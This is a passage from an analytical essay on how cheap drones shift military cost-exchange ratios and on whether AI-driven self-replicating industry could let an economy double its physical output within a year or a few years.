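Quality has mattered even among these cheap weapons. Russia increasingly uses jet-powered Shaheds, which fly much faster than the propeller version. In the same week, Ukraine stopped 91 percent of the slower drones and 77 percent of the jet-powered ones. A jet-powered drone was therefore about two and a half times as likely to get through, so it would be worth up to two and a half times the price. Jet-powered drones made up 59 percent of the launches but nearly 80 percent of the drones Ukraine failed to stop.

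Ukraine's defences seem to be adapting. In October, when Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones, Ukraine stopped 66 percent of the jet-powered ones, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). That rate may not last. The aviation expert Bohdan Dolintse said in UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones* (2026) that Russia planned to make at least 3,000 jet-powered drones a month by the end of the year, but that it was unclear whether its industry could. The General Staff's October figures imply that Russia launched roughly 3,900 jet-powered drones that month, so either it was using up a stockpile or its factories were already ahead of the plan. Dolintse's estimate that Ukraine stops 95 to 99 percent of conventional drones is higher than the General Staff's.

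If Russia could launch ten times as many drones, or 2,730 a day, the number getting through would depend on whether Ukraine could keep stopping the same share. If it still stopped 83 percent, about 460 would get through. But a defence has only so many crews, radars and interceptors. The naval theorist Wayne Hughes included this limit in a model of missile battles between ships, in which the defenders stop a certain number of missiles in each salvo and the rest get through. If Ukraine could stop at most 300 drones a day, more than 2,400 of the 2,730 would get through. Automated industry would matter most in this second case, because every drone beyond the limit would reach its target area.

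On the ground, drones have been better at stopping movement than at enabling it. Scharre writes that having drones constantly overhead has made it hard for either side to mass forces. Under the square law, an attacker gains by concentrating, but a concentrated force is easy to see and draws attacks from every drone within range. Defenders can stay hidden and dispersed, so the attackers face aimed fire and have to reply largely with unaimed fire. MacKay advises a tank commander to force the enemy into this position. Adding drones on both sides makes it more dangerous to concentrate, so it can deepen a deadlock even while casualties rise.

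The deadlock in Ukraine is weaker evidence about an AI race than it first appears, because both armies there have very large numbers of drones. An industrial leader might have enough to watch and attack every enemy position while shooting down most of the drones sent against its own troops. Major powers have never fought a war with such an imbalance. A defender might need only a modest number of drones to make roads and open ground too dangerous to use, and then even a side with a large advantage would advance slowly and with heavy losses.

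### The price of defence in the Iran war

During the 2026 war with Iran, the defenders used up their best weapons too quickly. Scharre reports that the United States, Israel and the Gulf states shot down 1,700 Iranian ballistic missiles and drones. A Shahed drone costs about $35,000, or $7,000 by some recent estimates, while a Patriot interceptor costs $4 million. A defender who uses one Patriot on one Shahed therefore spends about 114 times as much as the attacker, or 571 times on the lower estimate. Analysts call this comparison the cost-exchange ratio.

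Comparing the cost of an interceptor with the cost of the weapon it shoots down can mislead, because it leaves out the value of what the interceptor protects. Iranian missiles destroyed an American E-3 early-warning aircraft worth $300 million, which left the United States with 15 of them and no prospect of a replacement for years. A $4 million interceptor would have been well worth firing to save it. The United States is also much richer than Iran, so it could afford an unfavourable cost ratio for some time.

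Since the war began, Scharre writes, the United States has used about half of its Patriot missiles and 50 to 80 percent of its THAAD interceptors, which defend against ballistic missiles. Replacing them will take years. Military Strategy Magazine likewise argues, based on the war, that the ability to absorb and replace losses now matters more than avoiding detection.

Lanchester's equations favour the expensive side by leaving out ammunition. If each of RAND's 300 fighters carried six missiles and half of the missiles hit, the fighters could destroy 900 drones before they had to return to reload, and the last 50 drones would face no missiles. A larger attacking force would have more drones left over. Cheap drones can also use up interceptors that a defender needs for something more dangerous. Ukraine has been desperately short of Patriot missiles to use against Russian ballistic missiles,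 and President Zelenskyy complained that the United States was giving priority to the Middle East, according to UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026). Drones that draw Patriots in one region can therefore weaken a defence in another.

Drones have done similar damage at sea. Ukraine sank 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in the first two years of the war with drone boats and anti-ship missiles. A drone boat costs about $300,000 and can disable a warship worth hundreds of millions. Warships are large, valuable and hard to hide, so this is the best case for a cheap attacker.

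### Cheaper ways to shoot down drones

Defenders have begun to use cheap weapons of their own. The American Coyote interceptor costs about $125,000, and the Merops interceptor drone about $15,000. That is less than half the price of a $35,000 Shahed drone, but about twice the price of a $7,000 one.

A more useful comparison is what each side pays for a result. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an Army War College article, recommends that the American military judge weapons by cost per effect. At Ukraine's November interception rate for slower drones, Russia has to launch about eleven to get one through, which costs $385,000 at $35,000 each. If Ukraine stopped the other ten with one Merops interceptor each, it would spend $150,000, compared with $1.25 million for Coyotes and $40 million for Patriots. Ukraine would also have to pay for whatever the eleventh drone hit, and for interceptors that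 missed. Even so, cheap interceptors could let a defender sustain an exchange that would otherwise be ruinous.

Cheap interceptors can lose their advantage when the attacker changes its drones. Ukrainian crews told the BBC that some Shaheds had become too fast for their interceptor drones. Faster interceptors and faster Shaheds will probably both cost more, and it is not obvious which price will rise more. Both sides can also automate production, and cheap interceptors help the weaker side only if it can make enough of them. If one side's factories grew much faster than the other's, it could build cheap attack drones and interceptors in numbers the other could not match.

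Lasers and microwave weapons could cost much less per shot because they use electricity instead of missiles. A laser burns through one drone at a time and needs a clear line of sight. Suppose a laser has a range of three kilometres and needs five seconds to destroy each drone. Drones flying at 50 metres a second would reach it in a minute, so it could destroy at most 12. An attacker could beat it by sending 13 at once, so a defender would need many lasers to stop a large swarm. Microwaves are a greater threat to a dense swarm because they can disable the electronics of several drones at once, but the beam weakens with distance and designers can shield the electronics.

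Neither weapon has become a main part of Ukraine's defence. The General Staff listed aircraft, anti-aircraft missiles, electronic warfare, mobile gun teams and drone units as the forces that defended the country in late November 2026. If microwave weapons became reliable and plentiful, they would undermine the strategy of winning by numbers more than any other defence discussed here, because they would return the advantage to the side with fewer, better weapons.

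### Do drones favour attack or defence?

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara et al., 2022) disputes three popular beliefs: that drones favour the attacker, that they help weak states against strong ones, and that they remove the need for close combat. It argues that air warfare has always been a competition between hiding and finding, and that drones are vulnerable to air defences and jamming and work best with support from other forces. It draws on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, which involved far fewer drones than the war in Ukraine does today.

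Later evidence best supports the first part of their argument. Ukraine stops more than four in five long-range drones, and neither side has turned drones into a decisive offensive. There is less support for the second part. Ukraine crippled a Russian fleet with hardly any navy of its own, and Iran made the world's strongest military use up half its Patriot interceptors. In close combat, drones have replaced artillery as the main cause of Russian casualties, but armies still need soldiers to take and hold ground.

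Some of the disagreement is about the word "revolution". Vernon, in *Imagining the Drone Air Force*, argues that today's drones do some existing jobs at much lower cost, rather than being a new category of weapon. An FPV drone, for instance, does part of the work of an attack helicopter. This is probably right, but the industrial argument depends mostly on that lower cost. A country can overwhelm a rival with an old kind of weapon if it can afford a thousand times as many.

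Whether cheap drones favour attack or defence depends on what the attacker wants. It has become easier to destroy exposed, expensive targets, even far from the front, as Iran's strikes on American bases showed, but harder to cross open ground and occupy territory. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from the American think tank SCSP, concludes that a more transparent battlefield favours the defender but also raises the risk that one side will strike first.

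To destroy power stations and factories, an industrial leader would mainly need enough long-range drones to overwhelm the defences. But conquest would require moving forces through territory where even a weaker enemy could hide cheap weapons. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Buy Our Way Out* points out that an army can build missiles and drones into shipping containers that look like any other cargo until the weapons fire. Even an attacker that produced many times more weapons than the defender might not know which containers to hit.

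## What self-replicating industry means

Self-replicating industry means factories, machines and robots that together can make more of themselves, including all their parts, without human labour. Each addition helps to make the next. To build many times more drones than its rival, a country would first need many times more factories, machine tools and power stations. Building those takes workers, whose numbers grow slowly, and self-replicating industry would remove that limit.

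In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect industry to replicate through a network of machines, and think a single robot that builds a copy of itself is unlikely. A machine in the network doesn't have to make itself if the others can make it. Mines supply ore, smelters turn it into metal, machine tools cut the metal into parts, and robots assemble the parts into more mining equipment, smelters, machine tools and robots. The network also has to build more of the power plants that run it.

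The world economy already replicates itself, but it relies on billions of workers. For one country to have a self-replicating industry, robots would have to replace the workers at every step, and the country would have to make whatever it now imports.

### Why one missing part can stop growth

Closure is the share of an industrial system's inputs that the system can make itself. A system with full closure needs only raw materials and energy from outside.

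Suppose a country has a million robots, which in a year can make every part of another million robots except the chips. If chips are unlimited, the number of robots doubles every year and reaches 32 million after five years. If the country can import chips for only a million robots a year, it has 6 million after five years. Chips might be a thousandth of each robot's mass, so this industry could have 99.9 percent closure by mass and still lose most of its growth. A stockpile would help, since chips are small, but the country would need 31 million sets for five years of doubling. Analysts disagree about how quickly chip production could expand.

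Filling one gap in an industry can open others. A country that builds its own chip factory needs the machines and chemicals that go into it, and then the machines that make those. According to Freitas and Zachary (1981), this process ends only if each kind of part the industry must make requires, on average, less than one new kind. If an industry starts with 1,000 kinds of part and each requires an average of 0.5 new kinds, it must eventually make 2,000. At an average of 0.9 the total is 10,000, and at 1 or more the list never ends.

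### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machines

John von Neumann was the first to study machine reproduction seriously, in the 1940s. He imagined a machine that carries a tape of instructions and sits in a "sea" of spare parts. Following the tape, it picks up parts, checks whether each is the right one, and joins them into a second machine. It then copies the tape into the second machine and switches it on. This design answered an old objection that a machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine copies it directly.

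Von Neumann later worked out a mathematical version on a grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and the states of its four neighbours. He showed that a pattern on this grid could carry out any computation, build other patterns and reproduce itself.

This proved that machine reproduction involves no logical contradiction, but it left out most of the industrial problem because it assumed a supply of ready-made parts. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) gives an extreme example: a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot can "reproduce" very easily. A claim that a machine can copy itself therefore means little unless it specifies what the machine starts with.

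### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team tried to design a factory that could build a copy of itself from lunar soil. A 100-ton "seed" would land on the Moon and unfold into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots would dig up soil and bring it to a chemical plant, which would extract the useful elements. A fabrication section would cast and cut them into parts, and an assembly section would turn the parts into machines. Paving robots would melt soil into slabs to extend the floor, and a roof of solar cells would provide the power. After a year of setting up, the factory would produce 100 tons of its own components each working year, enough for a second factory.

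If every factory then built one copy of itself a year, there would be 512 factories after ten working years, with an output of 51,200 tons a year. If all the factories instead worked together on one new factory at a time, each new one could start helping sooner. Their number would then grow about 2.7-fold each working year instead of doubling, and would reach 12,367, with an output of 1.2 million tons a year, 24 times as much. Those ten working years would take twenty calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night.

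The team acknowledged that its numbers were crude. Its estimates for the machinery that makes the parts ranged from 137 kilograms to 20.4 tons, a 150-fold difference. It allowed 3 tons for making electronics but left that mass out of the total. Electronics production is probably the weakest part of the design, because a modern chip factory is an enormous building full of specialised equipment. Freitas and Gilbreath presented the seed as a proof of principle, and the design can't support a stronger claim.

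The study's findings on closure have held up better. Earlier work on space manufacturing had suggested that a lunar plant could make 90 to 96 percent of what it needed. Earth could send the rest, nicknamed "vitamin parts", which would be light but hard to make, such as microelectronics and ball bearings. The last few percent would require by far the most processing. The team calculated that a factory could get 90 percent of its materials by processing at most 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product. For 100 percent, it would need 45 kilograms if the design used only 18 chemical elements, and almost 3,000 if it used the 84 elements in American industry.

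Ores on Earth are much richer than lunar soil, but designers here could still simplify their machines to make closure easier. They could also start with partial closure. *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, a later plan for the Moon, begins with remotely operated equipment that makes only some of its own parts and works towards making all of them. A country could do the same by importing its vitamin parts at first, though a rival could then slow its expansion by refusing to sell them.

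### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar use the term "industrial explosion" for rapid, possibly accelerating growth in physical output once robots can build more robots and factories. They expect it to start after AI has transformed cognitive work, because less data is available on physical tasks and because a company can copy a finished AI system immediately but needs years to manufacture millions of robots.

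The first stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe needs no new robots. AI would direct manual workers through their phones, as in Shulman's account, and reorganise their factories. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a factor of 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run organisations and 2 for office workers moving into manual jobs, then round the result down from 12.

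Two of these factors have some evidence behind them. Studies within firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, and the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. But the idea that AI advice could bring everyone up to that level is a guess. Some of the best firms' advantage may come from better machines, and some from better workers, in which case the estimate counts the effect of better workers twice. The case for the last factor is weaker still. Manual workers far outnumber office workers worldwide, and adding people to a factory doesn't double its output if the machines are already busy. Any gain from these factors would happen only once, and a gain of two or three times seems easier to defend than one of ten.

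In the second stage, robots take over the physical work as well, and growth no longer depends on the number of people. Many of the early robots might be humanoid, because people designed today's equipment for human bodies. More specialised machines would probably replace them later.

The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. Davidson and Hadshar argue that designers would keep making the machines smaller because small things are faster to build, just as bacteria reproduce faster than large animals. This stage is the most speculative, since nobody has built such a machine.

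### Where the one-year doubling time comes from

The doubling time is how long a stock, such as the world's robots, takes to grow to twice its size. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time for the start of the second stage in two ways. Both assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it.

One estimate starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment it used. If it could turn all that value into more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that highly capable AI would make the same machines two to four times as productive, cutting the doubling time to a year or less. The two-year figure is based on official statistics, but the speed-up is a guess. The calculation also leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that factories depend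 on, and it assumes that all output can become buildings and equipment, although a bakery, for example, can't produce machine tools. Economists can account for the links between industries with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others.

The other estimate starts from a robot's earnings. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and did twice as much per hour would earn $240,000 a year, so a robot that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one or two years, because the robots would also need new factories, which are expensive to build quickly. They then halve that time, assuming AI would eliminate the cost of human engineers and managers. They rightly put less weight on this method, because it values a robot's work at today's wage, and wages for manual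 work would probably fall if robots became plentiful.

Both methods give a doubling time of about a year, but only with a favourable guess about AI. Davidson and Hadshar call their essay a rough research note. In the main text they put the initial doubling time at around a year, but in the appendix they conclude that it is likely to be a few years. Over six years, an economy that doubles every year grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every three years grows only fourfold.

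They also point out that the solar panel, smartphone and electric car industries have each doubled in about two years. But those industries could draw parts and workers from a much larger economy, which an economy doubling as a whole cannot do.

### Could growth speed up?

Production usually gets cheaper with experience. Davidson and Hadshar argue that if robots became twice as easy to make, the same industry could make them twice as fast and the growth rate would double. Studies of other industries suggest how much experience this might take. In the economy as a whole, production has to double about three times before costs halve. Estimates range from 1 to 10 doublings for chemicals and from 1 to 2.5 for hardware. Davidson and Hadshar expect 1 to 5 for robots.

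If the stock of robots doubles every year, nine doublings take nine years and multiply it by 512. If the growth rate also doubles after every three doublings of the stock, the same increase takes five and a quarter years. It takes seven years if the growth rate doubles after every five doublings of the stock, and about two years if it doubles after each one.

Researchers have measured these learning curves, but not for self-replicating robots. The only figure specific to robots comes from the investment company ARK Invest, which doesn't publish the raw data. Davidson and Hadshar admit that a single type of equipment with a slower curve could slow down the rest. For example, cheaper robots would not double the economy any faster if new power stations still took three years to build.

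One suggested limit on how fast robot populations could double is days or weeks, based on fruit flies, which can double in days, and rats, which can double in about six weeks. Flies and rats are a poor model for industry because they have so little closure: they eat food that other organisms have already made, much as von Neumann's machine picked finished parts out of its sea. They also don't establish a maximum speed, since evolution did not select them only for fast reproduction. They show that complex things can reproduce quickly under good conditions, but that falls far short of showing that steelworks can do the same.

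### What robots can do in late 2026

The world's factories had 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Manufacturers installed just over 600,000 that year. To double the total in one year, they would have to install more than eight times that number.

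Robots that make robots are not new. Freitas and Zachary describe a plant that the Japanese company Fanuc planned to open in 1980, where robots would make other robots mostly unaided, with a staff of 100. Fanuc expected that within five years 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual workforce, would produce $300 million worth of goods a year. But automating one factory does little to automate the mines, steelworks and component makers that supply it, and the number of robots in the world still takes about seven years to double.

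Humanoid robots are much rarer. The federation counted about 7,000 sales for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Many of these went to researchers or to companies collecting training data, and carmakers were trying out fewer than a hundred in any one plant. Counts that include consumer models come to about 13,000. Production is rising fast. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, reports more shipments in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and Bank of America forecasts 90,000 for the full year. Tesla has begun early production of its Optimus robot on a line designed to make a million a year, though Elon Musk expects reaching that rate to take a year or longer, according to Owens (2026) in *Tesla begins humanoid production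 in California*.

People still build the robots, so this growth is not yet self-replication. 1X, a California company that makes home robots, winds its own copper coils and makes its own motors and batteries, which gives it unusually high closure for a robot maker. But as of May 2026 it was not using its robots to build more robots, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotics startup plans to build 10,000 home robots in California* (2026), and its founder said it needed many more skilled workers.

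Humanoid robots in factories mostly do simple, repetitive tasks. In June 2026 the Chinese company Agibot ran eight robots continuously for six days on a tablet production line, where they loaded, unloaded and moved products. The company says they also separated good units from faulty ones without a mistake (Dünya, *İnsansı robotlarda yeni dönem başlıyor! 2027'de fabrikalara toplu giriş yapacaklar*). At a BMW plant in South Carolina, robots made by Figure AI loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds, according to International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026*. The trial lasted eleven months, and one full-time employee would have worked more hours in that time than all the robots combined.

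Humanoid robots' limited abilities are now a bigger obstacle than their price. Unitree's G1 costs $13,500 and 1X's Neo costs $20,000, far less than the $100,000 that Davidson and Hadshar assumed. By their method, a $20,000 robot would pay for itself in a month, but only if it earned $240,000 a year. No humanoid on sale can do one skilled worker's job, let alone the work of six. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, likewise argues that the test has moved from whether robots can be made in quantity to whether they work reliably and cheaply enough.

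People still do the skilled assembly, and humanoids have yet to match human dexterity or the speed of conventional factory machines. Better AI could make a robot more skilled without changing its body, so some of these jobs could disappear quickly. Supplying the parts may take longer. Musk says almost every component of Optimus is new and has no existing supply chain, according to the Bulgarian site Таралеж in *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*. Even a robot that could do every job in Tesla's factory would need parts from other factories, most of which would still need people.

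## How fast an automated economy could double

A robot factory can grow only as fast as its suppliers, and they have suppliers of their own. Researchers can use the input-output tables that governments publish to estimate how fast a whole economy could double. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, combines the American tables with official figures on buildings and equipment. Binder concludes that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Davidson and Hadshar, using rougher methods for Forethought, reached a similar figure.

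### Input-output tables and the Von Neumann growth rate

In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis, which uses tables of what each industry needs from others to make its product. A table might show, for example, how many dollars' worth of electricity, ore and machining go into each dollar's worth of aluminium. In 1945 Leontief projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

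John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. This is now called the Von Neumann growth rate. For example, suppose an economy has 100 machines and two industries, steelmaking and machine-building. In a year, one machine can either make 10 tons of steel or build two new machines, using 5 tons of steel for each. Nothing wears out and nobody consumes anything.

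If 50 machines make steel and 50 build machines, the economy makes 500 tons of steel in a year, exactly enough for 100 new machines, and it doubles. Any other split is slower. With 60 machine-builders and 40 steelmakers, there is only enough steel for 80 new machines, and with 40 machine-builders and 60 steelmakers, the machine-builders can build only 80. The Von Neumann growth rate of this economy is therefore one doubling a year.

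A real economy starts with the wrong mix of machines. Suppose it has 90 machines that make steel and 10 that build machines, and none can switch tasks once built. The best plan is to build only more machine-building machines until there are equal numbers of each type.

| Year | Steelmakers | Machine-builders | Steel made (tons) | New machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 900 | 20 |
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 900 | 60 |
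| 3 | 90 | 90 | 900 | 180 |
| 4 | 180 | 180 | 1,800 | 360 |
| 5 | 360 | 360 | 3,600 | 720 |

Machine-building triples in year 2 and again in year 3, but steel output does not double until year 4. From then on, everything doubles every year.

With hundreds of industries, the same calculation needs a computer. It looks for the largest growth rate g that satisfies

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is a list of every industry's output. Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out buildings and equipment, and gBx is the new buildings and equipment they need to grow at rate g. Only one mix of industries can sustain the fastest rate. Binder's rates compound continuously, so the doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by the rate.

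### Binder's central estimate

Binder's series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives the details. It uses the American tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries, and assumes those industries keep their existing production methods. Binder first supposes labour is free, then adds the cost of the robots and computers that would replace workers.

In the central case, a robot body costs $30,000. If it worked around the clock and replaced labour at $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that matching a human brain takes about a quadrillion calculations a second. At that rate, an eight-chip server, which costs about $425,000 with its share of the data centre, could do the thinking of more than a hundred workers, partly because it can run all year while people work only about 2,000 hours.

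The growth rate also depends on how intensively factories are used. "Full production" means no machine stands idle during existing shifts. "Emergency" means staffing every plant day and night, as in a war, with stops for maintenance. The last row of the table is a theoretical maximum with no stops.

| Factory use | Free labour | Central costs | Robots and computing cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
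| As today | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full production | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Emergency | 0.85 (0.81 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 years) |

Binder's main case assumes emergency use and central cost estimates. The economy then grows at a rate of 0.788 a year and doubles in ten and a half months. Expensive robots would slow this growth only a little, because robots and data centres would make up only about 2 percent of output. Most of the effort would go into construction, machinery and metals.

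Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match a brain spans a factor of 10,000, so a tenfold increase in costs doesn't cover all of it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a simpler model and find that very fast growth looks unlikely at current chip prices if matching a brain takes ten times the computing power of Carlsmith's central estimate. Their model is more pessimistic partly because it assigns computing power full-time to replace each worker, although people work less than a quarter of the hours in a year. Chips are also getting cheaper, which makes fast growth more likely in both models. A $30,000 robot that can replace a skilled worker is a bigger assumption, since no humanoid on sale can do that at any price.

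Binder found similar rates for other rich countries using coarser data, so the result does not depend much on American conditions. Binder had no reliable figures for China but expects a somewhat higher rate there, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less machinery for the same output. If that is right, China would have a small advantage in any contest between automated economies.

### Delays, depletion and consumption

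Each row of the next table makes one change to the central case of 0.788 a year.

| Change | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Buildings delayed by 6 months, equipment by 5 weeks | 0.66 | 13 months |
| Buildings delayed by 2 years, equipment by 6 months | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Oil and gas extraction needs 5 times as much equipment | 0.58 | 14 months |
| All mining and drilling need 10 times as much equipment | 0.32 | 26 months |
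| Solar power with four hours of batteries replaces fossil fuels | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Nuclear power replaces fossil fuels | 0.50 | 17 months |

The delays are shorter than the construction time because builders use materials gradually. If a factory takes a year to build, its materials sit for about six months on average before they become useful. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Even a two-year construction time, with an average delay of one year, would leave a rate of about 0.6.

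Running out of metal ore would matter little for the first several doublings. Binder estimates that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two or three times as much equipment per ton, and that poorer ores of all kinds would reduce growth by about 0.02 a year. Oil is a more serious problem, because building enough capital for an economy four times the size would largely exhaust the world's reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate.

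Assuming twice as much mining equipment and modest construction delays, Binder gets a growth rate of 0.59 a year, a doubling time of 14 months. That looks too fast for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. The extra mining equipment is also meant to cover the cost of a renewable grid, but it lowers the rate only to 0.70 before delays. Binder's direct estimates for solar and nuclear power are 0.45 and 0.50, and a solar grid would need far more than four hours of batteries to run factories all night. In the article for a general audience, Binder puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one. A government in an arms race might keep burning coal to grow faster.

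People would also want to consume some of the output. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder estimates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. With all the other adjustments and a standard economic model of how people weigh present against future consumption, the annual growth rate falls to 0.32 and the doubling time rises to 2.2 years.

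Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion to be possible, but thinks the analyses give very little idea of how likely one is. This is a fair summary, because the Von Neumann growth rate is a limit on how fast an automated economy could grow, and Binder assumes the economy is automated.

### Faster methods and the limits of electricity

Existing production methods suit a world where workers are expensive and have to be on site. Binder later estimated how much faster the economy could grow if AI chose methods to suit cheap robots, still without inventing anything. Removing offices and other things that exist only for human workers would raise the growth rate to 0.88 a year, including construction delays. Running average factories more like the best ones, building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and using more robot labour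 instead of specialised machinery would raise it to about 1.3 or 1.4.

Old methods could help too. A 1947 steel mill employed more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per ton of steel. With free labour, the American economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as the economy of 2017. When Binder chooses the best method for each of 97 comparable products from five years between 1947 and 2017, and adds most of the other improvements, the rate reaches 1.7 to 1.8.

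Binder's overall estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The best-supported part is the effect of removing offices. The estimate for replacing machinery with robot labour relies on studies of small wage changes, which Binder applies to a 92 percent fall in the cost of labour. The overall estimate also leaves out consumption and resource depletion. An economy without fossil fuels would lose most of the gain. In a separate calculation that also removes offices, Binder finds a growth rate of 1.15 a year with fossil fuels and 0.48 with solar power.

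Solar power slows growth because today's solar farms take a long time to produce as much energy as was used to build them. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its energy payback time is ten days, and an economy running on such panels cannot grow faster than they can replace that energy. The payback time for solar power in the American tables is about 1.6 years, counting everything the suppliers use.

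Today's solar panels contain a lot of material to help them survive for 25 years outdoors. Binder calculates that panels designed to last one year, along with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, could generate as much energy as it took to build them in about ten days. Including the factories that make the panels and the delays in building them, the power system could double in about 16 days, with a range of ten days to a month across different designs.

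These figures cover only the power system, so they do not mean a whole economy could double in 16 days. They also assume decades of engineering progress, including a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. With existing methods, free energy would raise the rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder thinks chips, robots and vehicles, which have longer supply chains, might be harder to speed up than energy.

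### Why the first doubling takes years

These steady rates don't describe the first few years after automation. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models how the American economy could move from its present mix of industries to the mix that grows fastest. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1 percent of output to 17 percent, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent. Binder assumes that consumption stays at today's level and that an ideal planner decides where each industry's output goes.

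As in the two-industry example, industries that start small grow first. Machinery and metals double within months. Electricity and other utilities take longest, because they are already a large part of the economy and power stations are expensive. Binder uses utility output as a rough measure of the size of the whole economy. With factories working as they do today, the first doubling of utility output takes 4.3 years and the second takes 1.9. With emergency working, the first takes 2.4 years and the second 1.4.

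Those figures assume that every new factory starts producing as soon as someone pays for it. With a half-year delay and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even with emergency working, and the second takes 2.3 years. With a one-year delay and 30 percent reinvested, the first takes 6.7 years. Stripping existing buildings for parts would save a few months at most, since people still use most of those buildings, and parts from houses are of little use in factories.

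Robots would multiply faster than the rest of the economy. With emergency working, Binder's model projects about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. They would not have enough machine tools, metal and power stations to work with.

The model counts time from when AI and robots can do every job, which might be well after a company announces AGI. If companies had already spent years building data centres, power stations and robot factories by then, the economy would begin closer to the right mix, which would help it grow faster. But no real government or market plans as well as Binder's ideal planner.

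A country that automated everything six months before its rival might have many more machine tools when the rival caught up, but little extra electricity and few extra finished goods. Short races are also harder because they leave less time for growth. Economists have proved, in the turnpike theorem, that the fastest way to reach almost any distant goal is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the desired product near the end. A government that wanted as many drones as possible in eight years would spend most of that time making machine tools and power stations. If it expected a war next year, it would have to build drones immediately and give up much of the growth.

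### Could chip production keep up?

Every robot in Binder's model needs a computer, and chip factories are among the hardest factories to build. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* compares how AI could speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chips. It concludes that making more chips probably involves the longest delays, because robots would have to build and run whole chip factories and even mine the raw materials.

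Binder replies that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost. If chip factories take longer to build, the economy can start more of them sooner. The numbers support this for the first few years. On Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, one eight-chip server can control 30 robots, so 20 million robots would need about 5 million AI chips, which the chip industry could supply today. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, they would need 53 million. For 300 million robots, the total is 80 million chips on the central estimate and 800 million on the higher one, not counting chips for AI that does office work.

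The reply is weaker for later doublings. An input-output table shows what chips cost but not how quickly production could grow. More money may not help much if only a few firms know how to make the equipment. Binder's data on buildings and machinery cover only about 70 broad industry groups, so chip factories are given the average figures for the larger group they belong to. Binder acknowledges not having studied the problem in detail and accepts that the broad groups could hide a bottleneck.

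A single country might also be unable to reach Binder's growth rates, which assume an economy that makes everything itself by American methods. The most advanced chips depend on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and the American tables contain no method for making those machines. A country could use older kinds of chip, which are much easier to produce in quantity but use more electricity for the same work. Chips seem unlikely to prevent the first doubling or two, but after that they are the most plausible single reason why the real doubling time might be several years.

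### Unautomated tasks, missing customers and regulation

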